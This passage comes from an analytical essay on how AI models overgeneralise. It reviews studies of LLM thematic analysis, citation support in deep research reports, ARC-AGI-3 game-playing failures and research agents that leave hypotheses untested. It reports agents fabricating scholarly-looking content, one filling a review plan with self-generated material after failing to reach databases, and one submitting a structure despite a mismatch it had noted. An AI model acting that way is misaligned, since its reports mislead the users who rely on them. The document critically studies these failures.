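Both quotations are real, and both citations lead to the right transcript. But of the other eight nurses, four never mentioned monitoring and four said their managers had left them alone more since the app arrived. Checking the quotations would not reveal the problem, because the evidence against the theme is in the transcripts the model did not cite.

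The two nurses' view may still matter, since a hospital should know if even a few of its staff feel watched, but it is an error to attribute that view to nurses in general.

A model can more easily mistake a rare view for a common one when it reads more transcripts, because a large enough collection contains two vivid quotations for almost any theme. Suppose one person in 20 holds a view and mentions it when interviewed. The chance that at least two people mention it is about 9% with ten interviews and about 96% with 100.

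### How researchers turn interviews into themes

*Thematic analysis* is a widely used method for finding patterns in interviews and other texts. Many researchers follow six phases set out by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, which Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, describe roughly as follows:

1. Read the transcripts repeatedly to become familiar with them.
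2. Attach short labels, called *codes*, to passages that could help answer the research question.
3. Group codes with similar meanings into candidate themes.
4. Review the candidate themes and look for better groupings.
5. Define and name the final themes.
6. Write up the analysis, with extracts from the interviews.

A code describes one passage, so anyone can compare the code with the passage. "Feels watched at work" is a fair code for either of the nurses' quotations. The risk of unsupported generalisation grows in the third phase, when the analyst makes claims about many passages. The risk also depends on where the themes come from. In *deductive* analysis, the researcher fixes the codes or themes in advance and looks for passages that fit them, while in *inductive* analysis the researcher develops them from the interviews.

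### Model themes compared with human ones

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) compared a human analyst with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on interviews from a human-robot interaction (HRI) study. The interviewees were 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. The human analyst specialised in disability in education. Both the analyst and the model worked inductively through Braun and Clarke's phases of thematic analysis, and each produced five themes.

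The researchers measured whether the two analyses grouped the same remarks together, regardless of the groups' names. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes, well above chance but far from close agreement. For example, the model split the remarks that the analyst had filed under "power dynamics" fairly evenly among three themes.

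Two sound analyses can organise the same remarks differently, so low agreement doesn't show that the model's themes were unsupported. Markelius and colleagues therefore also compared the wording of six pairs of codes, the three most similar and the three least similar. One student had found the robot's hand movements overwhelming "for someone who has anxiety", which the model coded as "Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users". The researchers object that this turns one student's experience into a claim about a population. Their objection is debatable, since "someone who has anxiety" already suggests more people than the speaker. They also give a clearer example, in which a student worried that robots might have biases "like sexism, racism, and ableism". The model's code, "AI bias and discrimination", left out ableism, the only item specific to disabled people.

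Markelius and colleagues conclude that such differences are systematic, but their evidence is weak because it rests on six codes, chosen from the extremes and rated by one researcher. They also cite an earlier case study from the charity sector, which found that the language model agreed substantially with people on deductive themes but tended to overgeneralise on inductive ones.

Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, tested GPT-4o on 99 interviews with healthcare workers who had completed a stressful simulation in virtual reality. The model produced 22 detailed codes, compared with 65 from the human analysis. It stopped finding new codes within 20 transcripts, or within 15 when it could consult Braun and Clarke's method. The human analyst also found the most frequent codes within 20 to 30 transcripts, but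 needed all 99 to find the scattered ones, such as the different things that made the simulation seem real.

Parkington and colleagues treat the model's early stop as a sign of efficiency. The human result suggests, less favourably, that the model settled on broad categories early and fitted the remaining interviews into them. This would be a form of premature abstraction even though the model processed every transcript. The model's output lacked three of the nine human themes, with or without the added method. In both conditions, the model also missed 190 (44%) of the 428 passages that people selected from a sample of 20 transcripts.

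Themes can also be broad without making any claim. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, used GPT-4o-mini to find themes in focus groups and interviews with families affected by congenital heart defects. They matched each generated theme with the closest one from an earlier human analysis. Three of the pairs were:

| Generated theme | Closest human theme |
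|---|---|
| Parenting & family dynamics | Change in parent role as child transitions |
| Emotional experiences of parents | Rarely receive specialized mental health care |
| Support networks & community | Lack connection to peers affected by SV-CHD |

SV-CHD is a type of heart defect in which only one of the heart's two pumping chambers works properly. The last two human themes are claims that a hospital could act on and that more interviews could refute. The generated themes are names of topics rather than claims, so they cannot go beyond the evidence.

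Yi and colleagues report average similarities of 0.487 and 0.494 between generated and human themes in their two sets of transcripts. A program computes these scores by comparing the meanings of phrases, and they are a poor measure of agreement. It gave "Balancing caregiving & professional responsibilities" and "Partnership with the care team" a score of 0.558, although the researchers consider these different ideas.

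Some results are more favourable. Martinez Montes and colleagues had four experts blindly compare human and model codes for 15 interviews about software engineers' well-being. The experts preferred the model's codes 61% of the time, but they also found that models split the data unnecessarily and sometimes produced themes with unclear boundaries. The 61% preference is therefore evidence that models can label passages well, but not a good test of whether they can draw conclusions from a whole collection. Another study, cited by Markelius and colleagues, found about 80% agreement between human and model themes in healthcare research, with better results for descriptive themes than for interpretive ones.

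Models also save time. The work with GPT-4o took one researcher about 40 hours, compared with about 110 hours for the human analysis.

### The lack of a correct set of themes

These comparisons all treat human analysis as the standard, but human analysts can produce different themes from the same interviews. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies of thematic analysis with language models and found no universally accepted way to evaluate the results. A surgeon they interviewed, who had done such analysis by hand, said that judging inductive themes can feel like "shooting in the dark". One model theme may correspond to several human themes, and some human themes may have no counterpart.

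Markelius and colleagues had only one human analyst, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed with the first much better than the model did. Parkington and colleagues report strong agreement (a kappa of 0.84), which according to their methods section was between two human coders, although their abstract reads as though it were between GPT-4o and people. That figure doesn't help answer the question, because both coders were applying an existing list of codes rather than devising their own.

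A set of documents can support more than one theme, but not every theme. One analyst might organise the nurses' interviews around monitoring and another around control over working hours. Neither could correctly report that nurses in general feel watched, because four of the nurses interviewed said nearly the opposite.

### Citation support in long research reports

*Deep research agents* search the web in many steps, read what they find and write a long report with citations. Evaluations of these reports can measure *citation support*, the share of statements that the sources back up, and *conclusion support*, whether the evidence as a whole justifies the report's conclusions. A report with 20 accurate quotations from the nurses and a wrong one-sentence conclusion about surveillance would still score 95% for citation support.

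*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems and split the answers into statements. GPT-5 then judged whether each source a system listed supported each statement in its answer. In August 2025, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Gemini's was 53.6%.

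These percentages are less precise than they look. The judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human ones in a check of 100 cases. About 15% of the sources were unreadable and therefore excluded, so some statements may have counted as unsupported because their source was behind a paywall. The measure also covers only statements relevant to the question. By the paper's averages, this leaves about 124 statements per report for GPT-5 and about three for Gemini.

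Checking each statement against one source at a time is also a poor test of synthesis. It would miss the support for a conclusion that follows from ten studies together but appears in none of them, and it would accept "Nurses experience the app as surveillance" if a single blog post made the same claim.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how often answers to debate questions were one-sided, which is closer to testing a conclusion. Deep research agents gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of these questions. But the questions were leading, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, so an agent that gave only the requested reasons would count as one-sided. An answer with 30 statements for one side and one for the other would count as balanced. Neither rating shows whether the conclusion matched the evidence.

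*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the technology company OPPO, sorts the failures in whole reports into 14 types, in a taxonomy called DEFT. Human experts and language models derived the types from about 1,000 reports. Fabricated content that imitates scholarship was the most common type, at 18.95% of failures. Gathering too little outside information accounted for 16.30%, and failing to integrate several sources for 2.91%.

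Unsupported synthesis may be more common than the small share for integration suggests. DEFT counts overconfident, unverified conclusions in a separate category, which makes up another 4.31% of recorded failures, and an agent that gathers too little information may also draw unsupported conclusions. All of these figures are shares of recorded failures, so they do not show how many reports had each fault.

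In one published case, a clear example of premature abstraction, Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors using bibliographic databases. It planned 11 chapters and recognised that it could not access the databases, but then filled in the plan with material it had generated itself.

The same team scored reports against 419 checklist items for 100 tasks. MiroFlow, an open-source agent system, did best in English, passing 72% of the items, but only 23% of its citations were accurate. Many items require a report to cover a subject, such as both the benefits and the risks of talking to AI, so a report can pass them without evidence for its conclusions.

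### Newer evaluations and support for conclusions

Researchers have begun to evaluate more than individual citations. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) scores citations, intermediate claims and the final answer separately from the report's general quality. Many models did relatively well on report quality but substantially worse on the other three. Of these tests, this one most directly measures whether conclusions are supported, because a well-written report can still lose marks for its claims and its answer.

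Singha Roy and colleagues measured how far claims exceed the documents cited for them, and found overstated claims in reports by all seven systems they tested. They argue that a yes-or-no verdict is too crude for synthesis, because a report can present mixed or conditional evidence as decisive even when its claims are individually supported. *DeepFact* (2026) treats generalisation errors as a separate category of mistake in research reports, such as applying a global trend to a particular region without evidence from that region.

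When several agents work on a report, the agent that writes it may see only the notes other agents made from the sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares each sentence of a report with these notes to identify which agent introduced a mistake. A sentence can match the notes and still be wrong if the notes overstated the source.

| Evaluation | What it compares | Does it test the overall conclusion? |
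|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Each relevant statement with each listed source | No, although it records one-sided answers |
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | Reports with failure types, checklists and citations | Only indirectly |
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Each sentence with other agents' notes | No |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | The strength of each claim with its cited documents | Partly, one claim at a time |
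| *HiEviDR-Bench* | Citations, intermediate claims and final answer with the evidence | Yes |

Part of the difficulty comes from how agents find sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that similarity search finds papers on the same topic as a claim, whether they support or refute it. It also notes that the final report contains no record of how the agent reconciled conflicting evidence. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion would have to repeat the research to find out what the agent ignored.

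### Tracing, counting and searching for exceptions

One remedy is *provenance tracking*, which records where each part of an analysis came from. Yi and colleagues' 2026 system gives every quotation, code, subtheme and theme an identifier and logs each time an agent merges, moves or deletes one. A researcher can follow a theme back to the exact turn in a transcript.

The published example traces the theme "Emotional and psychological impacts" to a subtheme about the need for counselling, then to a code about parents actively seeking information, and finally to a participant who said that counselling "should be mandatory". If that quotation is the evidence for that code, the link is weak, because demanding counselling is not the same as seeking information. A reader can notice this from the record, but the record cannot establish that the quotation supports the code. None of the paper's three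 experiments tested whether tracing helped people catch unsupported themes.

Tracing a theme back to the transcripts also requires real quotations. When GPT-4o could consult Braun and Clarke's method in a study by Parkington and colleagues, 68 of the 251 excerpts it returned (27%) were its own interpretive summaries. A program could catch these by searching the transcripts for each excerpt's exact words.

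Yi and colleagues also tested whether codes were useful beyond the text that produced them. Their system devised codes from 80% of each collection, and a model then tried to apply them to the remaining 20%. After refinement, the share of codes used at least once ranged from 7% for Reddit posts about stress to 62% for one set of family interviews. Refinement improved the overall quality scores, but the researchers used the same held-out text to choose the best of up to ten versions, which would improve the scores somewhat by chance. An unused code is not necessarily wrong, since a rare experience may not recur in a fifth of the text.

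Counting how many nurses supported the surveillance theme would have exposed the problem with it. Links to supporting quotations would not have, because both quotations do support the theme. In their 2025 review, Yi and colleagues propose reporting how many participants each theme represents. Here, two nurses supported the theme, four contradicted it and four did not mention the subject. To get these numbers, someone has to classify all ten transcripts, including the eight that the model did not quote.

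A system can easily lose cases that contradict a theme before anyone counts them. The 2026 system merges some rare codes into broader ones and drops others. This tidies the list, but the dropped codes might include the only exception to a theme.

In *ScholarStack* (2026), a system for scientific agents, each synthesis lists the studies considered and marks every cited finding as supporting, opposing or limiting the conclusion. This would keep exceptions to the conclusion visible. *AutoVerifier* (2026) checks whether sources are independent, based on shared authors, institutions and citations. Without this check, five articles that repeat one survey could look like five separate pieces of evidence.

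Another approach is to make a model identify which statements are its own synthesis. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tests this by comparing model syntheses with a manual review of 102 articles. The prompt required each tool to label every statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles, and not to claim a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. Reviewers can then concentrate on the inferences, which they cannot verify by looking up one page.

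Deliberately searching for counterexamples would take less work than classifying everything, although no published study appears to have measured how well it works for themes. The nurses' interviews suggest that even a small search could be useful. A reviewer who picked three of the eight uncited transcripts at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one nurse who contradicted the theme. Finding rare exceptions would take more reading.

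Simply asking an agent to reconsider its report is less promising. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that citation support fell after revision for several agents. After reflecting on its own draft, Perplexity's Sonar agent produced reports with no citations 68% of the time. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims per report across the kinds of revision tested.

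## Rules inferred too early in unfamiliar games

Someone playing a game can test a rule by making the next move, whereas usually no single passage could refute a theme drawn from many interviews. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI agents on 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation built by hand and supplies without instructions. The player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize records the moves and any reasoning the model returns, so researchers can see when a model adopted a rule and what it had observed by then.

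The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine and extend its rules. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and reserves the rest for a competition.

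A model's score on a level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human needed on a first attempt and *a* is the number the model used, with a cap slightly above human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the total, so a model that clears only that level can score at most 4.8%.

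### Three failures in the replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game and asked the coding agents Codex and Claude Code to compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings by hand, which could remove failures the agents had misread but not necessarily add those they had missed. ARC Prize does not report how often each failure occurred, so its examples show that the failures happen but not how common they are.

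In the game cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to recreate a target picture. Opus noticed by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined these observations into a plan, and scored 0%. ARC Prize considers this the dominant pattern, in which a model correctly observes a local effect but fails to work out how the game uses it. In cn04, Opus found the right interaction, rotating a shape and then placing it, but inferred a false rule and pursued the wrong kind of overlap and a meaningless sign of progress.

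The second failure was mistaking an unknown game for a familiar one. The game ls20 is about key combinations, but GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball bounces off a paddle and breaks bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the trace: "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". The Decoder calls this a completely baseless assumption, which is harsh, because the sentence is hedged and the guess did no harm until GPT-5.5 spent its actions on the mechanics of the wrong game. Both models also compared games to Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and others, although any resemblance was weak evidence because the designers had tried to avoid existing games.

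In the game ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game requires matching shapes and pushing. ARC Prize also mentions a second character that the player can switch to, so a click may have transferred control to that character, which could look like a jump. On level 2, Opus adopted the theory "click each target to fill it", and the run never recovered.

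Winning level 1 was poor evidence for teleportation. If players who understand the click clear the level 90% of the time and players who believe in teleportation clear it 75% of the time, someone who considered the two theories equally likely should lower their confidence in teleportation to about 45% after a win. First levels are also easy enough that random play sometimes clears them, once in 355 attempts in ls20.

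### A wrong theory and no theory

ARC Prize says the models differ in how they compress observations, which here means replacing many observations with a shorter rule that accounts for them. Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all. In the game ar25, where movement is mirrored, Opus recognised this by step 4 and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but instead of committing to it, went on to interpret the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

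Only Opus's failure is premature abstraction. GPT-5.5's is nearly the opposite, and telling it to be more cautious would probably have made it worse.

The contrast may be partly due to how ARC Prize obtained the traces. Opus's traces came from the standard setup. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default test, so the analysts used a separate "analysis mode" that elicited more explicit descriptions of how the model interpreted the game. Having to describe its interpretations may have led GPT-5.5 to produce more of them.

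### Reasoning lost between moves

GPT-5.5 may also have reopened questions because it could not remember settling them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blames much of its models' confusion on the *harness*, the software that feeds a model inputs, runs its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see only its past moves and brief notes.

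The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 grids at once, while some levels take a person hundreds of actions.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, with two settings changed. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. In OpenAI's demonstration video, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The experiment is good evidence that memory mattered because it compares the same model under different settings, although OpenAI has an interest in a higher score. It doesn't show how much each setting contributed.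 GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

ARC Prize used a plain harness because a score from a harness built around particular games partly measures the ingenuity of whoever wrote it. Researchers it hired had built harnesses around a few public games, and the results on other games were extremely uneven. With one of them, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted that OpenAI's settings were different from such harnesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but not to general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report the settings and costs clearly.

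### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores on the semi-private games for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
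|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, low effort no longer did worse than none. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which it can carry forward, while a model with low effort does some of that work in private reasoning, which the Standard harness discards after every move. ARC Prize does not discuss this explanation, and nobody seems to have tested it.

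Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different harnesses. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

Astra's 62.7% is still far above Claude Opus 5's 30.2% in July and GPT-5.5's 0.43% months earlier. The Standard harness does not keep hidden reasoning, so retained reasoning cannot explain Astra's score. Astra must have become better at inferring rules, writing down what it would need later, or both.

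Astra's notes suggest both. They condense a grid of 4,096 cells into a line or two of shorthand that Astra invented for the game. In s5i5, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. A note from wa30 gives the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it is facing. These notes also compress the game, but into a working model of it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it was not finding solutions by trying everything.

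Familiarity with this kind of game may explain some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it.

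### Executable models and replay

An agent that can run code has a stricter way to check its theory of a game, which is to write the theory as a program and see whether the program reproduces what happened. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much this helps. He gave the same coding agent, Codex, four sets of requirements:

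- In the *textual* version, the agent had to keep a written description of the rules.
- The *executable* version also required a program that simulated the game and helped plan moves.
- The *simplification* version added prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The *verification* version added templates and a program that replayed every recorded attempt in the simulation. After each action, the simulated grid had to match the real one in every cell.

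All four versions could run code and keep files, so even the textual agent could write a quick script. The table shows average scores, in percent, on the 25 public games.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
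| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The verification agent scored highest every time, but its lead over the textual agent ranged from 2 to 13 points, and each agent played each game only once. It also used about two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price. Stronger models and more reasoning effort often made a larger difference than verification. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the textual agent completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Evidently, a capable agent can win the public games without imposed checks.

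Astra wrote some checks of its own when ARC Prize ran it in a harness with a code sandbox. For a maze game with moving patrols, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed.

Replay would probably have exposed Opus's mistake in ka59. If a click transfers control and leaves the first character in place, a program that simulated teleportation would have moved that character, and the grids would not have matched. But a program that passes the replay test has only been shown to match the moves made so far. It can still fail on the next one, like the polynomial through 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. Replay also doesn't stop an agent from pursuing a bad idea. In a set of runs that Rodionov discarded after a computer restarted, the verification agent took 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61.

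### How much was lost memory

Rodionov's results for individual games are strong evidence that GPT-5.5 could infer rules it had missed in ARC Prize's test. With extra high effort, it completed every level of cd82, ls20 and ka59 in all four versions. One of these games was the one it had mistaken for Breakout.

Rodionov's setup also differed from ARC Prize's in ways other than memory. His agent could run code, had instructions to record its hypotheses and the evidence for them, and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level, whereas ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions. GPT-5.5 also came out after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them. This is less of a concern for GPT-5.4, which was already on the leaderboard when the benchmark launched and still completed cd82 in seven of eight runs.

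For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's two settings account for 25 of the 38.3 points. Nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so the share of their failures due to lost memory is unknown. Lost memory seems a plausible cause of GPT-5.5's indecision, since a model that has to interpret the game from scratch after every move will have trouble sticking to one theory.

Lost memory explains Opus's errors less well than poor inference does. In cd82, Opus made both observations it needed within six steps, long before any grid would have dropped out of view. In ka59, it went wrong by keeping its theory. The harness may still have contributed, because a brief note that clicking teleports the character could remain after Opus's doubts about it were lost. But Opus could have tested that claim with a few clicks, so much of the failure was due to poor inference.

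### Exact feedback and claims that nothing checks

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games also give exact feedback: if a model wrongly predicts what a key does, the next grid shows the error. A manager who reads that customers are losing trust gets no such feedback, and a student cannot repeat last Thursday without the deadline to see whether stress caused the bad night. Astra's success therefore shows that a model can find and correct rules when its environment exposes mistakes, but not that it will hold back from stating a rule when it lacks that feedback. Some research agents leave hypotheses untested even when they could run the experiment.

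Every ARC-AGI-3 game also has rules to find, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a model for always assuming there is a rule. A game whose keys worked at random would be the equivalent of null data, and a model that described its mechanics would be making them up.

The score depends on a model's actions, not on whether its beliefs about the game are correct, so Opus earned 2.04% on ka59 for clearing a level it had misunderstood. High scores are better evidence of understanding because later levels depend on more of the rules, but a winning model could still hold false beliefs that never affected its moves. Rodionov's published files include his agents' descriptions of each game, so someone could compare these with the actual rules and count the false claims made by agents that won.

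## Hypotheses left untested by research agents

A research agent usually has to choose an experiment that could prove its hypothesis wrong, whereas a game player gets feedback with every move. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents choose such experiments, using more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains.

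In four of the domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure. A fifth, planning a chemical synthesis, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, which are hypothesis-driven, the agent identifies an unknown molecule from its spectra, determines which metal ions are in a solution, or works out the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. It has the tools to test its hypotheses. In the ion task, for example, it can add reagents and run flame tests in a simulated laboratory.

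Agents scored almost perfectly on some of the guided procedural tasks, but even the best combination of model and software scored below 60% on the broadest versions of the molecule and ion tasks.

### How a trace becomes a graph

To study the reasoning behind these scores, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of traces, 626 according to the paper's appendix. It labelled the steps in each trace:

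- A *hypothesis* is a claim or best guess that the agent could still revise.
- A *test* is any action that seeks new scientific information.
- *Evidence* is whatever a tool returns.
- A *judgment* interprets evidence instead of only repeating it.
- A *commitment* is an answer that the agent refuses to revise although the evidence does not yet fully support it.

In a second pass, the annotator drew arrows between related steps, such as from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it. An *update* is an arrow from one hypothesis to its revised version. A program then searched each graph for predefined patterns, such as a hypothesis with no arrow to a test, which is an untested claim.

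One published trace comes from the molecule task. The agent looked at a proton NMR spectrum, which shows the surroundings of a molecule's hydrogen atoms. Under the annotation rules, the steps look like this:

| Step | Label | Arrow from an earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns the NMR spectrum | Evidence | From the request for the spectrum |
| The agent infers methylene groups, an acetyl group and a benzene ring | Hypothesis | From the spectrum |
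| The agent requests a mass spectrum | Test | None from the hypothesis |

The hypothesis counts as untested because no arrow connects it to a test. This is debatable, since acetyl groups and benzene rings often break off as fragments with masses of 43 and 77, so a mass spectrum can be a good test for both. The annotator could draw an arrow only if the text explicitly supported it, so an agent that intended the mass spectrum as a test but did not write this down would get the same graph.

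The failure is clearer in another trace, where the agent proposed an isopropyl ester. This structure should produce an NMR signal from six hydrogen atoms at 1.46 ppm, but the measured spectrum had a signal from only three, at 1.43 ppm. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway.

### What the rates count

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
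| The agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent left a hypothesis untested | 53% (63% in hypothesis-driven domains) |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically. The rates support this less strongly than they seem to, because a trace counts if it contains a single instance. The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused observation, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent made 22 observations per trace and each had a 5% chance of going unused, 68% of traces would contain at least one unused observation. Longer traces would also score worse on this measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and made the most tool calls, yet it left evidence unused in 81%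 of traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The annotation rules inflate this figure further by counting every tool reply as evidence, even a confirmation that a file has been copied, which no later step needs. This may be why unused evidence was more common in procedural domains (82%) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%). Some cases are still real failures. In one, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, then guessed without consulting the list.

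The figures on revision have a different problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The share of refuted hypotheses that agents revised would be more useful, and results for individual models give a rough idea of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21% and 24%. Agents therefore responded to contrary evidence fairly often, but far from reliably.

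Routine work that needs little testing cannot explain the rate of untested claims, because the rate was higher in the domains that most needed tests. The low rate of repeated testing is easier to excuse, because one decisive test may be enough and redundant experiments in the ion task use up a limited sample.

All the rates also depend on how well the annotator found the arrows. It was told to omit an arrow when uncertain, and it read 20 messages at a time, so it may have missed links between distant steps. A missing arrow can make a tested hypothesis look untested or a used observation look unused. Ríos-García and colleagues analysed only traces in which the agent had to write out its reasoning, but an agent can still drop an idea without saying so.

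### Human checks and a test without annotation

Three experts reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's annotations of 25 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. These figures are high partly because the experts judged labels that the model had already supplied and accepted nearly all of them. Their kappa was 0.067, so they rarely agreed on which labels were wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa of 0.853, but with two possible verdicts this adds no information, because it is calculated from the raw agreement alone (double it and subtract one). Reviewing the arrows already in a graph is also a weak way to find missing ones.

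The main results include no human baseline. Chemists who think aloud probably also mention ideas they never test, and nobody knows whether they would do so in fewer than 63% of traces.

A separate experiment is better evidence because it does not depend on annotation. Ríos-García and colleagues inserted part of an earlier run into an agent's history, repeated the run's tool calls so that the results were real, and let the agent continue. They chose tasks that agents normally solved 20% to 80% of the time. When they inserted nearly all of a failed run, success on the molecule and ion tasks fell to 12% or less. In a machine-learning task with a known procedure, it stayed at 40% or higher. Agents given a wrong line of reasoning about a molecule or solution therefore seldom recovered. In the ion task, however, agents may also have failed because the earlier run had used up much of the sample.

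### Whether better software could help

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning ability with separate quiz questions, then used these scores to predict how well the agents would do. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the *scaffold*, their name for the harness, accounted for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning and that developers need to train models to reason differently.

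This goes beyond the evidence, because the study compared only two scaffolds. They differed only in whether the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single text or made tool calls through a structured interface. A factor that hardly varies can explain very little variance, even if it is important. On ARC-AGI-3, changing two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Neither scaffold required agents to test a hypothesis before submitting it, so the study does not show whether such a requirement would work.

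The models are a further limitation, since developers have released several stronger generations since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Answers that survive the loss of their evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li tested newer models with a method that doesn't require interpreting traces. They made three edited versions of the data behind each of 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. One version preserved the evidence for the correct answer, one removed it, and one reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had worked.

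The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and the biomedical agent Biomni with Sonnet 5. The Claude Code agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and still answered 83% correctly with no data.

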